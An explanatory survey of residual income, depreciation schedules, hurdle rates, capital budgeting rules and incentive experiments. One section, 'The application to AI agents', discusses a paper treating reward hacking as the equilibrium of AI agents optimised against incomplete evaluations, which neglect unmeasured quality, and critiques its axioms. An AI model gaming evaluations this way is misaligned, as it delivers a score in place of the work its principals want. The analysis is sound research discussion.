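For example, a new plant may run at half capacity in its first year and at full capacity in the next two, giving the pattern 1, 2, 2. With a 10% cost of capital, S = 1/1.1 + 2/1.1² + 2/1.1³ = 4.065. If the plant costs 1,000, the charges are 246.0, 492.1 and 492.1.

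| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash if y = 260 | 260 | 520 | 520 | 1,056.8 |
| RI, relative-benefit | 14.0 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| RI, annuity | −142.1 | 117.9 | 117.9 | 56.8 |
| Cash if y = 240 | 240 | 480 | 480 | 975.5 |
| RI, relative-benefit | −6.0 | −12.1 | −12.1 | −24.5 |

With the annuity schedule, a manager who planned to leave after a year would reject the plant even at y = 260. With the relative-benefit charges, every manager has a reason to build at 260 and refuse at 240.

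The same algebra shows why the rule also works when the manager chooses how much to invest, which is the decision Rogerson's theorem covers. If the manager invests K and the cash in year t is xₜF(K), then RI in year t is (xₜ/S)(S × F(K) − K). The expression in the second pair of brackets is the NPV, so the K that maximises NPV also maximises RI in every year, and the manager gains nothing by trading one year's RI off against another's.

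Accounting practice can depart from this rule in either direction. In *Inter-temporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*, an early version of the work, Rogerson (1993) showed that deducting the whole cost of an intangible asset at once leads managers to underinvest. For tangible assets, he found that accounting practice at the time could cause underinvestment or overinvestment.

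### In what sense residual income is unique

Reichelstein (1997) argues in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation* that RI is the only measure with goal congruence among those that are weighted sums of a year's cash flow, depreciation, book value and new investment. Ordinary accounting profit is such a sum, with zero weight on book value, but it lacks goal congruence because it omits the cost of capital. For example, a machine that costs 1,000 and brings in 340 a year for three years adds 6.7 to profit every year under straight-line depreciation, but its NPV at a 10% cost of capital is −154.5.

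This result alone does not determine the depreciation schedule. If the manager's discount rate equals the owner's, the present-value identity applies and any schedule achieves goal congruence. Reichelstein shows that if the manager's rate could lie anywhere in a range, only one depreciation policy combined with residual income does so.

Uniqueness here depends on considering only measures that treat all assets alike. Baldenius, Nezlobin and Vaysman (2014), in *Managerial Performance Evaluation Under Uncertain Demand*, derive a related uniqueness result for measures that use the same weights for every asset. Using the same weights matters in a large division because head office wants to add up the figures for hundreds of assets before applying the weights.

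An owner who knows exactly how a manager values each year can make other depreciation schedules work. Dutta and Reichelstein show this with straight-line depreciation. If the bonus for the original machine depends only on year 1, the owner can set the capital charge at 6.9% of book value, because depreciation of 333.3 plus a charge of 69 is about the 402.1 that the annuity requires. If the bonus depends only on year 3, the right rate is 20.6%. For the plant that starts at half capacity, a bonus based on year 1 requires a rate of −8.7%. These figures are not ordinary interest rates, and the owner has to recalculate them whenever the bonus changes.

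With relative-benefit depreciation, the owner can change the manager's share of RI from year to year without discouraging good projects, because a good project raises RI in every year. Such changes are needed in Dutta and Reichelstein's model when effort is harder for the manager, or produces less, in some years than in others, since the owner then has to pay a larger share of RI in those years to motivate it. However, Cwynar observes that unfamiliar depreciation schedules are hard to explain to the managers whose pay depends on them.

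### When the owner doesn't know the pattern

The relative-benefit rule requires the owner to know when the benefits will arrive. For the plant above, an owner who wrongly assumed constant cash flows would use the annuity and produce the first-year RI of −142.1. The identity still holds, so a patient manager would see that the total is unaffected. But the error removes the rule's main advantage, which is that it works for impatient managers.

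In Rogerson's 1997 model, the company invests once, so the charges have to follow demand. Rogerson (2008) found a way to avoid this for companies that invest repeatedly. A company that buys machines every year can meet higher demand in year 3 by buying more machines for that year. An extra machine bought today is then useful in year 3 only because it reduces the capacity the company has to buy later, and that saving depends on the price of new machines.

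His relative replacement cost rule therefore sets each year's charge in proportion to the cost of replacing the surviving part of the asset with new equipment. The present value of the charges must again equal the purchase price. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 and stays fully productive for three years, while the price of new machines falls by 5% a year. The charges are in the proportions 1, 0.95 and 0.9025, so at a 10% discount rate they are 421.5, 400.5 and 380.4. The owner needs to know how machines wear out and how their price is changing, but not how demand will vary.

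Rogerson proves that these charges equal the rents a company would pay if it could hire the machines in a perfectly competitive market. The manager can then choose the right amount of capital by maximising the next year's income alone. This holds whatever the manager's discount rate, provided pay never falls when income rises. The proof assumes the company never wants fewer machines than it already has. If demand drops faster than the machines wear out, the company has idle capacity it would not have rented.

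The schedule may also depend on why an asset wears out. *Managerial performance evaluation for capacity investments* distinguishes assets that deteriorate with use from those that deteriorate with age, and a single large investment from a series of small additions.

### Setting the capital charge

The goal-congruence theorems leave out the manager's effort and assume that the manager gains no private benefit from spending. Dutta and Reichelstein add effort to the model and find that the owner should still use relative-benefit depreciation but set the capital charge at the hurdle rate.

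Suppose the cash from the 1,000 machine is equally likely to be any amount between 380 and 440 a year, and only the manager knows the amount. To motivate effort, the owner has to pay the manager 20% of RI. If the yearly charge is 402.1 and the machine will bring in 420, the manager collects 0.2 × 17.9 = 3.6 a year for having better information. The owner can reduce this payment by raising the yearly charge to some higher figure z, but the manager will then reject machines that bring in between 402.1 and z. The best z balances the two effects:

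z − 402.1 = 0.2 × (440 − z).

The left side is the yearly surplus lost on a machine at the cutoff. The right side reflects the 20% saved on each of the better machines when z rises by one. The solution is z = 408.4, and a machine that brings in 408.4 a year has a rate of return of 10.9%, which is the hurdle rate. With a 10.9% capital charge and the annuity schedule for that rate, the manager pays 408.4 a year and accepts exactly the machines the owner wants. This raises the machine opportunity's expected value to the owner, after the bonus, from 23.8 to 24.8, although the owner gives up the 10.5% of possible machines whose cash flows lie between 402.1 and 408.4.

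The cutoff is higher if the manager dislikes risk. Suppose the machine makes the bonus less certain, and the manager would give up 2 a year to avoid that uncertainty. The owner has to compensate the manager, so the cutoff rises to 410.1, a return of 11.1%. Raising the capital charge to 11.1% as well would count the risk twice. A manager facing a yearly charge of 410.1 would accept only machines that bring in at least 420.1, because it takes an extra 10 of RI to produce the extra 2 of bonus that would make up for the risk.

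To make the manager accept at 410.1, the owner has to cut the yearly charge to 400.1, a rate of 9.7%. The right charge rate is then below the 10% cost of capital even though the right hurdle rate is above it, a possibility that Dutta and Reichelstein point out. Of the division's risk, only the part that the project adds affects the hurdle rate or the charge.

A company therefore shouldn't assume that it can use the same rate to approve projects and to calculate RI. The correct gap between the two rates depends on how much risk managers bear and how strongly they dislike it, and head office would find both hard to measure.

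### Ranking projects when capital is scarce

So far the manager has only had to decide whether each project's NPV is positive. If the company has 1,000 to spend and several good projects that each cost 1,000, the manager has to find the best one, and relative-benefit depreciation does not guarantee that the manager will choose it.

The original machine has an NPV of 44.5 and an RI of 17.9 every year. The plant that starts at half capacity has an NPV of 56.8 and an RI of 14.0 in the first year and 27.9 in each of the next two. A manager who will leave after one year prefers the machine because its first-year RI is higher, and the owner loses 12.3 in NPV. Both projects have a positive RI every year, so both would have been acceptable if the company could afford them together.

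Cwynar describes the stricter condition needed here, which he calls perfect goal congruence, as requiring that a project with a higher NPV have a higher RI in every year. Relative-benefit depreciation fails this condition because it divides each project's NPV between years differently. Using the same division for all projects fixes the problem. If the accounts spread every project's NPV evenly, the machine's RI is still 17.9 a year, while the plant's is 56.8/2.487 = 22.8, so every manager prefers the plant.

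To produce that figure, the accountants have to change when they record revenue as well as costs. The plant's RI in year 1 must be 22.8, so with an annuity charge of 402.1 they must record revenue of 425.0, although only 260 of cash has come in. The owner knows that cash follows the pattern 1, 2, 2, so she can work out the later years' cash from the first year's 260. But each unit of cash in year 1 now adds 1.63 to recorded revenue, which magnifies any temporary good luck and gives the manager a reason to bring sales forward into that year.

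Accountants already record revenue ahead of cash on long construction contracts, usually in proportion to the share of total cost incurred so far. Dutta reports that goal congruence requires them to divide each year's cost by the contract's discounted total cost instead of the undiscounted total.

When divisions compete for the same money, head office can use an auction. In Dutta and Reichelstein's version, each division reports its project's rate of return. The division with the higher report gets the money, and head office sets the winner's capital charge at the rate the loser reported. Suppose one division has a machine that will bring in 430 a year, a return of 13.9%, and the other has one that will bring in 420, a return of 12.5%. The first wins and is charged 12.5%, or 420 a year. If the second claimed 15%, it would win but be charged 13.9%, or 430 a year, so its RI would be −10 a year.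 Neither division can lower its own charge by misreporting, so both do best to report truthfully.

Competition also reduces what the owner pays for the manager's information. With a 20% bonus, the winning manager receives 0.2 × (430 − 420) = 2.0 a year, compared with 0.2 × (430 − 408.4) = 4.3 without a rival. If the owner knows less about one division's projects, or has to pay more to motivate its manager, that division should need a higher return to win. If no rival's return exceeds a division's own hurdle rate, it is still charged the hurdle rate.

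### The options to leave capacity idle and to wait

Baldenius and colleagues show that the right depreciation schedule for a machine changes if the manager can switch it off when prices are low. In a simple example, a machine can make 100 units a year at a running cost of 5 per unit. The price is 9 in the first year, and each year after that it is equally likely to rise or fall by half. The expected price therefore stays at 9, and a machine that always ran would earn an expected 400 a year.

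In the second year the price is 13.5 or 4.5. At 4.5 the manager stops production to avoid a loss of 50, so expected earnings are (850 + 0)/2 = 425. In the third year the price is 20.25, 6.75 or 2.25, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and expected earnings are 469. Expected earnings grow over time because prices spread out, and the manager can benefit from high prices but stop production when low prices would cause a loss.

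If the machine costs 1,067, it just breaks even, and the right charges are 400, 425 and 469. The annuity would charge 429 every year, which is too much at the start. Baldenius and colleagues therefore recommend slower depreciation when demand is less certain, whereas financial accountants traditionally write off uncertain investments quickly. Their result reverses if the market is shrinking fast enough. The owner calculates the charges for a project that would just break even, so the owner doesn't need the manager's private forecast. The charges also don't depend on output, so the manager still runs the machine whenever the price exceeds the running cost.

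The option to delay an investment is harder to handle. Suppose the original machine brings in c each year if the company buys it now. If the manager waits a year, it will bring in either c + 60 or c − 60 each year, with equal probability, and the company can then buy it or drop the project. At c = 420, buying now has an NPV of 44.5. Waiting is worth ½ × (480 × 2.487 − 1,000)/1.1 = 88.0, because the company avoids buying a machine that brings in only 360. The owner should buy immediately only if c is at least 452.

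If the yearly charge is z, a manager who will leave after one year gains nothing by waiting and buys whenever c exceeds z. A manager who stays compares a sure c − z each year from now on with an even chance of c + 60 − z each year, starting a year later. The table shows the lowest c at which each of three managers would buy now.

| Capital charge rate | Yearly charge | Leaves after a year | Stays, discounts at 25% | Stays, discounts at 10% |
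|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 402 | 402 | 442 | 452 |
| 11.4% | 412 | 412 | 452 | 462 |
| 16.9% | 452 | 452 | 492 | 502 |

Managers who differ in patience need different charges. At the ordinary 10% charge, only the manager who is as patient as the owner chooses correctly, and the others buy too soon. Raising the charge to 16.9% makes the manager who is about to leave buy at the right time, but it makes the patient one wait too long. This is because the patient manager already takes the value of waiting into account, and the higher charge counts it again.

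Baldenius and colleagues prove more generally that no linear measure achieves goal congruence when investment can wait and the owner doesn't know the manager's time preferences. Their solution requires the owner to know the manager's discount rate and choose a capital charge to suit it, such as 11.4% for the manager who discounts at 25%. They contrast this with a 2005 model by Friedl in which everyone knows the value of waiting, so the owner can restore goal congruence by raising the hurdle rate or adding that value to the asset's recorded cost.

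The option to abandon a project after starting it causes fewer problems. *Residual Income-Based Compensation Plans for Controlling Investment Decisions Under Sequential Private Information* models a manager who learns more as the project proceeds, and finds that suitably constructed residual income measures still give managers the right incentives.

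## Theory: unmeasured quality and agents that like to spend

A manager judged on residual income chooses the right projects if the depreciation schedule and the capital charge are right. But this assumes that profit records everything the owner values, and that the manager gains nothing from the spending itself or from hiding what a project costs.

Suppose a division skips repairs that cost 20 and would have preserved 50 of a machine's value. The accountants depreciate the machine on the same schedule either way, so this year's RI rises by 20 while the owner loses a net 30. The loss may appear in the accounts only years later, when the machine breaks down under another manager. A different capital charge wouldn't help, because the charge depends on book value, which is the same with or without the repairs.

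### Several tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort between several tasks at a personal cost. The principal sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a salary plus a bonus on each signal. Since the salary can split the gains in any proportion, the best bonus rates maximise

principal's benefit − agent's personal cost − ½ρ × variance of the agent's pay,

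where ρ measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The principal has to allow for the agent's response, which is to choose the efforts that maximise the expected bonus minus the personal cost.

For example, a plant manager spends x hours a week on production and y on upkeep, and the principal can measure only production. The manager's personal cost is x² + xy + y² − 12x − 12y + 48. This cost is lowest, at zero, when the manager spends 4 hours on each task, so the manager works that much without any bonus. The xy term means that more hours on one task make hours on the other more tiring. With a bonus of b per hour of production, the manager maximises bx minus the personal cost, which requires

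2x + y = 12 + b and x + 2y = 12.

The solution is x = 4 + 2b/3 and y = 4 − b/3. An hour of production is worth 6 to the principal. The last three columns show the principal's payoff after compensating the manager for the personal cost, for three possible values of an hour of upkeep.

| Bonus | Production hours | Upkeep hours | Personal cost | Payoff if upkeep is worth 0 | Worth 6 | Worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
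| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 51 | 69 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 45 |

If upkeep is worthless, the best bonus is 6, the full value of an hour's production. If upkeep is worth 6 an hour, the best bonus is 3, and a bonus of 6 leaves the principal no better off than no bonus. If upkeep is worth 12 an hour, every bonus lowers the payoff. For example, a bonus of 3 adds two hours of production, worth 12 in total, but removes one hour of upkeep, also worth 12, and the principal still has to pay for the more tiring work.

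Noise in the measure reduces the best bonus further. If the manager needs an extra b²/3 for bearing the risk, the best bonus halves, to 3 when upkeep is worthless and 1.5 when it is worth 6.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the principal has a good measure of one task and the agent responds strongly to pay. They give the example of paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives, predicts that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort.

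The model also covers assets whose changes in value the accounts track poorly, like the machine that needed repairs. The bonus for output should be weak if the principal owns such an asset, to protect it, and stronger if the agent owns it, because the agent might otherwise use it too cautiously. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this could explain why franchisees have strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay.

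Another remedy is to give production and upkeep to different people, so that a strong bonus for one takes no hours from the other. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a manager who must divide one resource between two activities, so the activities cannot be given to different people. They find that the principal may do best by hiring someone who cares more about the badly measured activity than the principal does. In the plant example, a manager who valued an hour of upkeep at 6 and received a bonus of 6 for production would spend 6 hours on each. A principal that also valued upkeep at 6 would choose the same hours if it could measure both tasks. A manager who valued upkeep too highly would neglect production.

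### A measure that is right only on average

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that paying an agent on something other than the principal's objective does not in general produce the best decisions, even when the agent has only one task and is risk-neutral. How much the principal loses depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective.

The following example shows why. An hour of a manager's effort adds either 1 or 3 to the firm's value and either 1 or 3 to the measure, each with equal probability. The manager sees both numbers, then chooses an effort e at a personal cost of e²/2. If the bonus rate is b, the manager sets e equal to b times the amount an hour of effort adds to the measure.

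| Gains in value and in the measure | Best bonus rate | Principal's payoff at best rate | At a rate of 1 | At a rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −2 |
| One high when the other is low | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −4 |

In all three rows the average gain in the measure is 2, the same as the average gain in value. The principal loses money in the lower rows because the manager works hardest when the measure responds most, which may be when the work is worth least. An accurate average does not prevent this loss, and a stronger bonus makes the misdirected effort more expensive.

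### The application to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing what the designer wanted. They claim that any AI agent optimised against an evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover, and they base this on five axioms:

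1. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to allocate.
5. If the agent can combine T tools, quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

The main result uses the first four axioms and a separate assumption that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the quality dimensions. Let wᵢ be the principal's weight on dimension i, rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, the evaluation's influence on the agent. The agent's weight on the dimension is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

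Relative to the principal's weights, the agent's weights are therefore lowest on the uncovered dimensions. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension, and the agent allocates it so that the last unit adds the same weighted gain in each. If the agent put more effort into an uncovered dimension than the principal wants, it would have to do the same in every other dimension, and its total effort would exceed the budget. The agent therefore puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions.

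For instance, let quality in each of two dimensions be the square root of the effort spent on it, with 100 units of effort available. The principal values both equally and so wants 50 units spent on each, which gives a total quality of 14.1. The evaluation covers only the first dimension, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it spends 80 units on the first and 20 on the second, and total quality falls to 13.4.

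The underinvestment in Wang and Huang's proof depends on Axiom 2, but it also requires the added assumption that some dimensions of quality receive no reward weight at all. An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than quality and still reward all of them. For example, a single score equal to the sum of the two qualities would satisfy Axiom 2, and an agent maximising it would spend 50 units on each. Residual income with the right depreciation schedule is also a single number, yet it leads to the right decision about a project with many features.

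They respond to a similar objection by arguing that a single score controls the agent in only one direction. But the principal's objective in their model is itself one weighted sum, so if the score rises and falls with that sum, the other directions don't matter to the principal. The conclusion therefore depends on whether actual evaluations leave out or underweight something that matters. That is plausible for many evaluations, but it is an empirical claim that the axioms do not establish.

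Wang and Huang acknowledge that the result also weakens if the same effort improves both covered and uncovered dimensions. Careful reasoning, for example, may improve both measured accuracy and unmeasured coherence. If λ were zero, the agent would pursue the principal's objective whatever the evaluation covered.

Axiom 5 also supports the claim that the problem grows without limit as agents receive more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. If these minimums are exact and evaluators can cover five dimensions per tool, coverage falls from 91% to 48% to 10%.

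Wang and Huang infer that the distortion keeps rising, but the result they cite shows only that some distortion exists. If the square-root example is extended to these cases, with agent weights of 1 on covered dimensions and 0.5 on the rest, the principal loses 1.1% of the attainable quality with 10 tools, 5.3% with 20 and 3.5% with 100. The loss eventually shrinks because an agent evaluated on a small share of dimensions gives nearly all of them the right relative weights. Falling coverage can therefore increase the loss, but in this model it doesn't always.

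### Hidden costs and higher hurdle rates

Even when a project's value is fully measured, a problem remains if the manager can hide its cost. Here too, setting the hurdle rate above the cost of capital limits what a better-informed manager gains. Dutta and Reichelstein credit this reason for a higher hurdle rate to a 1985 model by Antle and Eppen.

Suppose a project will pay 132 in a year, which is worth 120 today at a 10% cost of capital. It costs 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability. Only the manager knows the cost, and the manager spends any leftover budget on perks. Head office can cap the budget, but a manager whose project costs less than the cap will still ask for the full amount.

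| Largest budget | Chance that the project goes ahead | Owner's gain if it does | Owner's expected gain | Manager's expected perks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 67% | 20 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 33% | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The best limit is 100, which amounts to a hurdle rate of 32%. Head office then rejects the project when it costs 110, although its return would be 20%, twice the cost of capital. It gives up a gain of 10 in one case out of three but saves 10 in perks in each of the other two.

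Head office also has to keep to the limit. When a manager truthfully reports a cost of 110, granting the money would bring the owner 10, so head office is tempted to make an exception. If managers expect exceptions, they will all report 110. Firms commonly use hurdle rates, but a rate above the cost of capital does not by itself show that head office is limiting perks, because it could have other causes.

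Antle and Eppen's argument predicts underinvestment. Dutta and Reichelstein point out that the prediction changes if managers like investing for its own sake, a preference known as empire building. In Harris and Raviv's models, this preference means even the best budgeting procedure can lead to too little or too much investment.

The best hurdle rate also depends on the probability of each cost. If the project has a 60% chance of costing 110 and a 20% chance each of costing 90 or 100, the owner still gains 10 with a limit of 110 but only 8 with a limit of 100. An owner entering an unfamiliar business may have no sound basis for choosing between these two sets of probabilities.

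### A spending cap with payments for restraint

In *Robust Capital Budgeting*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for a rule that needs no such probabilities. Head office knows only the highest present value that each unit of spending could return and the largest private benefit the manager could get from it. The manager knows the project and cares about both its profit and the private benefit. Head office judges each rule by its worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by using the rule rather than knowing the project and choosing the investment itself. If it instead minimised its largest possible monetary loss, it would never invest, because the project might be worthless.

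Suppose the budget is 100, each unit spent brings back at most 2, and the manager's private benefit is at most 1 per unit. If head office can't pay the manager to spend less, the best rule is to cap spending and let the manager choose freely below the cap. With a cap of c, head office forgoes a profit of 100 − c on the best possible project. On a worthless project, the manager's private benefit can just offset the loss, so the manager may spend up to the cap and lose head office c. Setting c = 50 makes the forgone profit and the loss equal, which minimizes the larger of the two.

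To set the cap, head office must still judge how good an exceptional project could be, though it no longer has to judge how likely one is. If each unit could bring back 4 instead of 2, head office would forgo up to 3 × (100 − c), and the best cap would be 75. A higher cost of capital lowers the present value of what a project brings back, and therefore lowers the cap.

Head office can do better by paying the manager to spend less. In the original example, the best payments are as follows.

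| Amount invested | 0 | 33.3 | 50 | 64.8 (the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the manager | 20.4 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0 |

Worst-case regret falls from 50 to 35.2, even though the cap rises from 50 to 64.8. A manager with a worthless project now prefers to invest nothing and take the 20.4, while one with an excellent project gives up the payment and spends the full cap. The worst remaining project recovers about 46% of what the manager spends, and its private benefit is just large enough for the manager to forgo the payments. The manager therefore spends 64.8, and head office loses 35.2. The payment must be zero at the cap because head office could subtract any amount paid there from every payment without changing the manager's choice.

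If the manager's private benefit could reach 2 per unit, payments would no longer help. A manager with a worthless project and a private benefit of 2 would gain exactly as much from each unit as an unbiased manager whose project returns 2, so no payment schedule could lead them to invest different amounts. Payments would also be too expensive, because each unit the biased manager doesn't spend saves head office 1, but head office would have to pay the manager 1 to replace the lost net benefit. The best rule would then be the cap of 50 without payments.

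Hu and colleagues show that if head office waits to see what the project produces and bases payments on output as well as investment, worst-case regret falls by at most one ninth. In the example, it falls from 35.2 to just above 33.3. Their contract pays for restraint only when the project fails to cover its cost. In that case, diminishing returns rule out any profit from investing more, so the payment doesn't discourage a worthwhile expansion.

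The remaining regret comes from projects that recover half of what the manager spends. Each unit spent loses head office 0.5 and gives the manager a net gain of 0.5, which is a private benefit of 1 minus the same 0.5 loss. Since head office cannot fine the manager, it can reduce the spending only by paying the manager enough to replace that gain. It therefore loses at least half the cap, whether through the project or through payments. With a cap of 66.7, the loss is 33.3, which equals the profit forgone on the best project. Measuring output more accurately would not change this.

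The limit of one ninth applies only to the worst case. Observing output might be worth much more on a company's usual projects. The model also leaves out the manager's effort in running the project, which is another reason to pay for results.

### A default, a gap and a permitted range

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a head office that cannot use payments but can choose its rule partly at random. The manager knows the right investment, which lies between 0 and 100, but always wants to invest a fixed amount more. Head office again minimises its worst-case loss, where the loss is the squared difference between the actual and the right investment.

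Suppose the manager wants to invest 50 too much. The error can be as large as 50 whether the manager has full discretion up to 100 or head office always invests 50. No fixed menu of permitted amounts does better, according to a proof by He and colleagues. Under any menu that lets the manager's information affect the decision, the manager will in some case overspend by at least 50. A cap alone does not help in this model, because the manager can still overspend by 50 below the cap. In Hu and colleagues' model, the possible loss grows with the amount spent, so a cap does limit it.

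Head office can do better with a lottery between two menus. With probability one third, it fixes the investment at 25, and otherwise it lets the manager choose any amount from 50 to 100. The fixed amount does badly when the right investment is high and the range when it is low, so mixing them reduces the worst average squared error from 2,500 to 1,875, equivalent to a constant error of 43.3.

The best rule reduces this figure to 40.8. It always allows a default investment of 40.8 and never allows anything between 40.8 and 59.2. Head office may also allow a range above this gap, with a floor and ceiling it draws at random. The gap is necessary because the manager wants 50 even when the right investment is zero, and would choose any amount inside the gap over the default because it is closer to 50.

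The floor makes the manager's choice depend on the project. If the floor is 70, the manager leaves the default of 40.8 only when they want to invest more than 55.4, the midpoint between the two. Since the manager wants to invest 50 too much, the right investment is then above 5.4. The ceiling limits how much the manager can invest once they leave the default. The same rule is still the best one if head office knows only that the manager wants at most 50 too much.

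The rule changes if the manager's bias depends on the right investment. If the bias is small when the right investment is low and rises quickly enough as it increases, head office should remove the gap and allow a continuous range of investments up to a random cap.

He and colleagues compare their rule to the stages of approval in large companies, where a project receives little money until it passes a test and much more afterwards. In one version, head office draws and announces a floor, the manager decides whether to apply, and a lottery determines whether the application succeeds. A real head office might find this hard to carry out, because it would have to reject some applications at random even though applying is itself evidence that the project deserves more than the default.

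## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory so far assumes that managers choose whatever raises the measure they are judged on. But managers may also care about doing the job well, avoid risk or make arithmetic mistakes. Researchers can't easily separate these influences using company records, because firms choose their measures and managers for their own reasons. In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same projects and change only the measure.

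### Pay based on earnings, ROI or residual income

*Do You Get What You Pay For?* (Arnold, Gillenkirch and Welker, 2006) tested the textbook predictions. Some participants acted as managers and made investment decisions under an earnings, ROI or RI measure. Others acted as owners and tried to predict the managers' decisions.

Each decision lasted one period, which removed the problem of choosing a depreciation schedule. Managers judged on residual income could therefore raise it only by raising net present value.

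On average, managers invested too much when judged on earnings and too little when judged on ROI, as the theory predicts. But most of them did not behave as predicted. The average can move in the predicted direction even if most managers ignore the incentive. For example, if 40 of 100 managers cut their investment from 10 to 5 and the other 60 stay at 10, the average falls to 8.

The owners expected earnings and ROI to influence managers more than they did. The owners revised their predictions after seeing managers' decisions in early rounds, but the predictions remained fairly inaccurate. An owner who expects every manager to respond fully to a bad measure will overestimate both the harm it does and the benefit of replacing it.

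### Managers who will soon leave

In theory, a manager who plans to leave after a year ignores any benefit that arrives later. In *Contracting on Contemporaneous versus Forward-Looking Measures*, Farrell, Kadous and Towry (2008) varied how long people expected to stay in a job and whether their bonus rewarded current results or a forward-looking measure. A forward-looking measure reflects the causes of future results. Customer satisfaction, for example, may predict next year's sales.

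Dos Santos (2015), summarising the experiment in *Comparing the Use of Forward-Looking and Contemporary Performance Measurement*, reports that the forward-looking bonus increased long-term effort more among people who would be in the job only a short time. This fits the theory, since people who stay will receive a bonus on the later results anyway.

Dos Santos ran an experiment with 76 students at two Brazilian universities, most of them studying accounting. Each student managed a series of copy shops and could spend up to 30,000 lira (the experiment's currency) per shop on customer service and on recruiting and training staff, with a minimum of 1,000 for each. Spending reduced the shop's profit that year but raised its later cash flow, with diminishing returns. The students were told to maximise the NPV of the shop's cash flows and could try out different amounts in a simulator. They moved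 to a new shop every year, so they never benefited from the later cash.

In the first five shops, every student received a fixed 1,500 lira per shop, worth one Brazilian real. In the next five, 25 students also received 5.85% of the shop's profit for the year, and another 25 received 4.5% of its economic profit. The remaining 26 stayed on fixed pay. The software calculated economic profit by multiplying the shop's expected NPV by the 15% cost of capital.

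| Pay in the last five shops | Spending per shop, first five | Spending per shop, last five | Times the student found the best amount, first five | Times the student found the best amount, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on the year's profit | 24,544 | 21,792 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| Bonus on economic profit | 22,968 | 27,648 | 1.52 | 2.60 |
| Fixed pay only | 22,231 | 23,600 | 1.19 | 1.50 |

Spending rose by 1,369 under fixed pay. Relative to that change, the profit bonus reduced spending by 4,121 and the economic profit bonus raised it by 3,311. The estimate for the profit bonus is probably too large. That group happened to spend the most before any bonus began, so part of its fall may be a return to a more typical level. In the last five shops, the profit bonus group spent only 1,808 less than the fixed-pay group. The economic profit group spent 4,048 more than the fixed-pay group in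 those shops, after starting 737 higher.

Dos Santos checked the spending results with a test that counts each student's five shops as separate observations, which can exaggerate their certainty. His test of how often students found the best amount uses one figure per student. It points the same way for both bonuses, with p-values of 0.003 for the profit bonus and below 0.001 for the economic profit bonus. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bonus had no effect.)

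Even the students with a profit bonus were far from purely selfish. If every lira they spent reduced the year's profit by one lira, a student who cared only about the bonus would have spent the minimum of 2,000 per shop instead of 21,792. That would have raised the student's pay by 5.85% × 19,792 = 1,158 lira, or about 0.77 real, per shop. Perhaps the students took their instructions seriously, or the amount was too small to matter to them.

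The fixed-pay group also spent more on the future than the group with a profit bonus and found the best amount more often. Dos Santos links this to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a salary can be better than a bonus based on a distorted measure.

He distinguishes his economic profit from ordinary residual income, which contains no forecast, but his measure does match the ideal version of RI. Under Rogerson's relative-benefit rule, an investment with constant benefits forever has a yearly RI equal to its NPV multiplied by the cost of capital, which is the formula the software used. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such a measure can motivate managers who are about to leave. But the software gave the students an honest forecast, whereas a company would usually depend on the manager's. Even with the right incentive, students paid on economic profit found the best amount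 in only about half of their shops.

### The same projects shown as ROI or as residual income

In *The Effect of Performance Measures on Risk in Capital Investment Decisions*, Brown, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a measure affects decisions even when pay doesn't depend on it. They changed only how the outcomes appeared on the screen and left the pay for each outcome unchanged.

One hundred people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, acted as division managers and chose between two projects five times. Half of them saw the possible outcomes as ROI and half as RI, next to the income in dollars and the probability of each outcome. They earned the right to make each choice by doing a short decoding task. They learned the results only at the end, so luck in one round could not affect the next choice.

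The division's required return was 10%. Every project needed $700 of capital and had an expected income of $202.50, an ROI of 28.9% or an RI of $132.50. Expected pay was also the same, and the projects differed only in the spread of their outcomes. A project that just met the required return paid the participant $0.20, and each further 10 percentage points of return added another $0.20.

| Project income | Shown as ROI | Shown as RI | Participant's bonus |
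|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3% | −$50 | $0 |
| $60 | 9% | −$10 | $0 |
| $70 | 10% | $0 | $0.20 |
| $140 | 20% | $70 | $0.40 |
| $280 | 40% | $210 | $0.80 |

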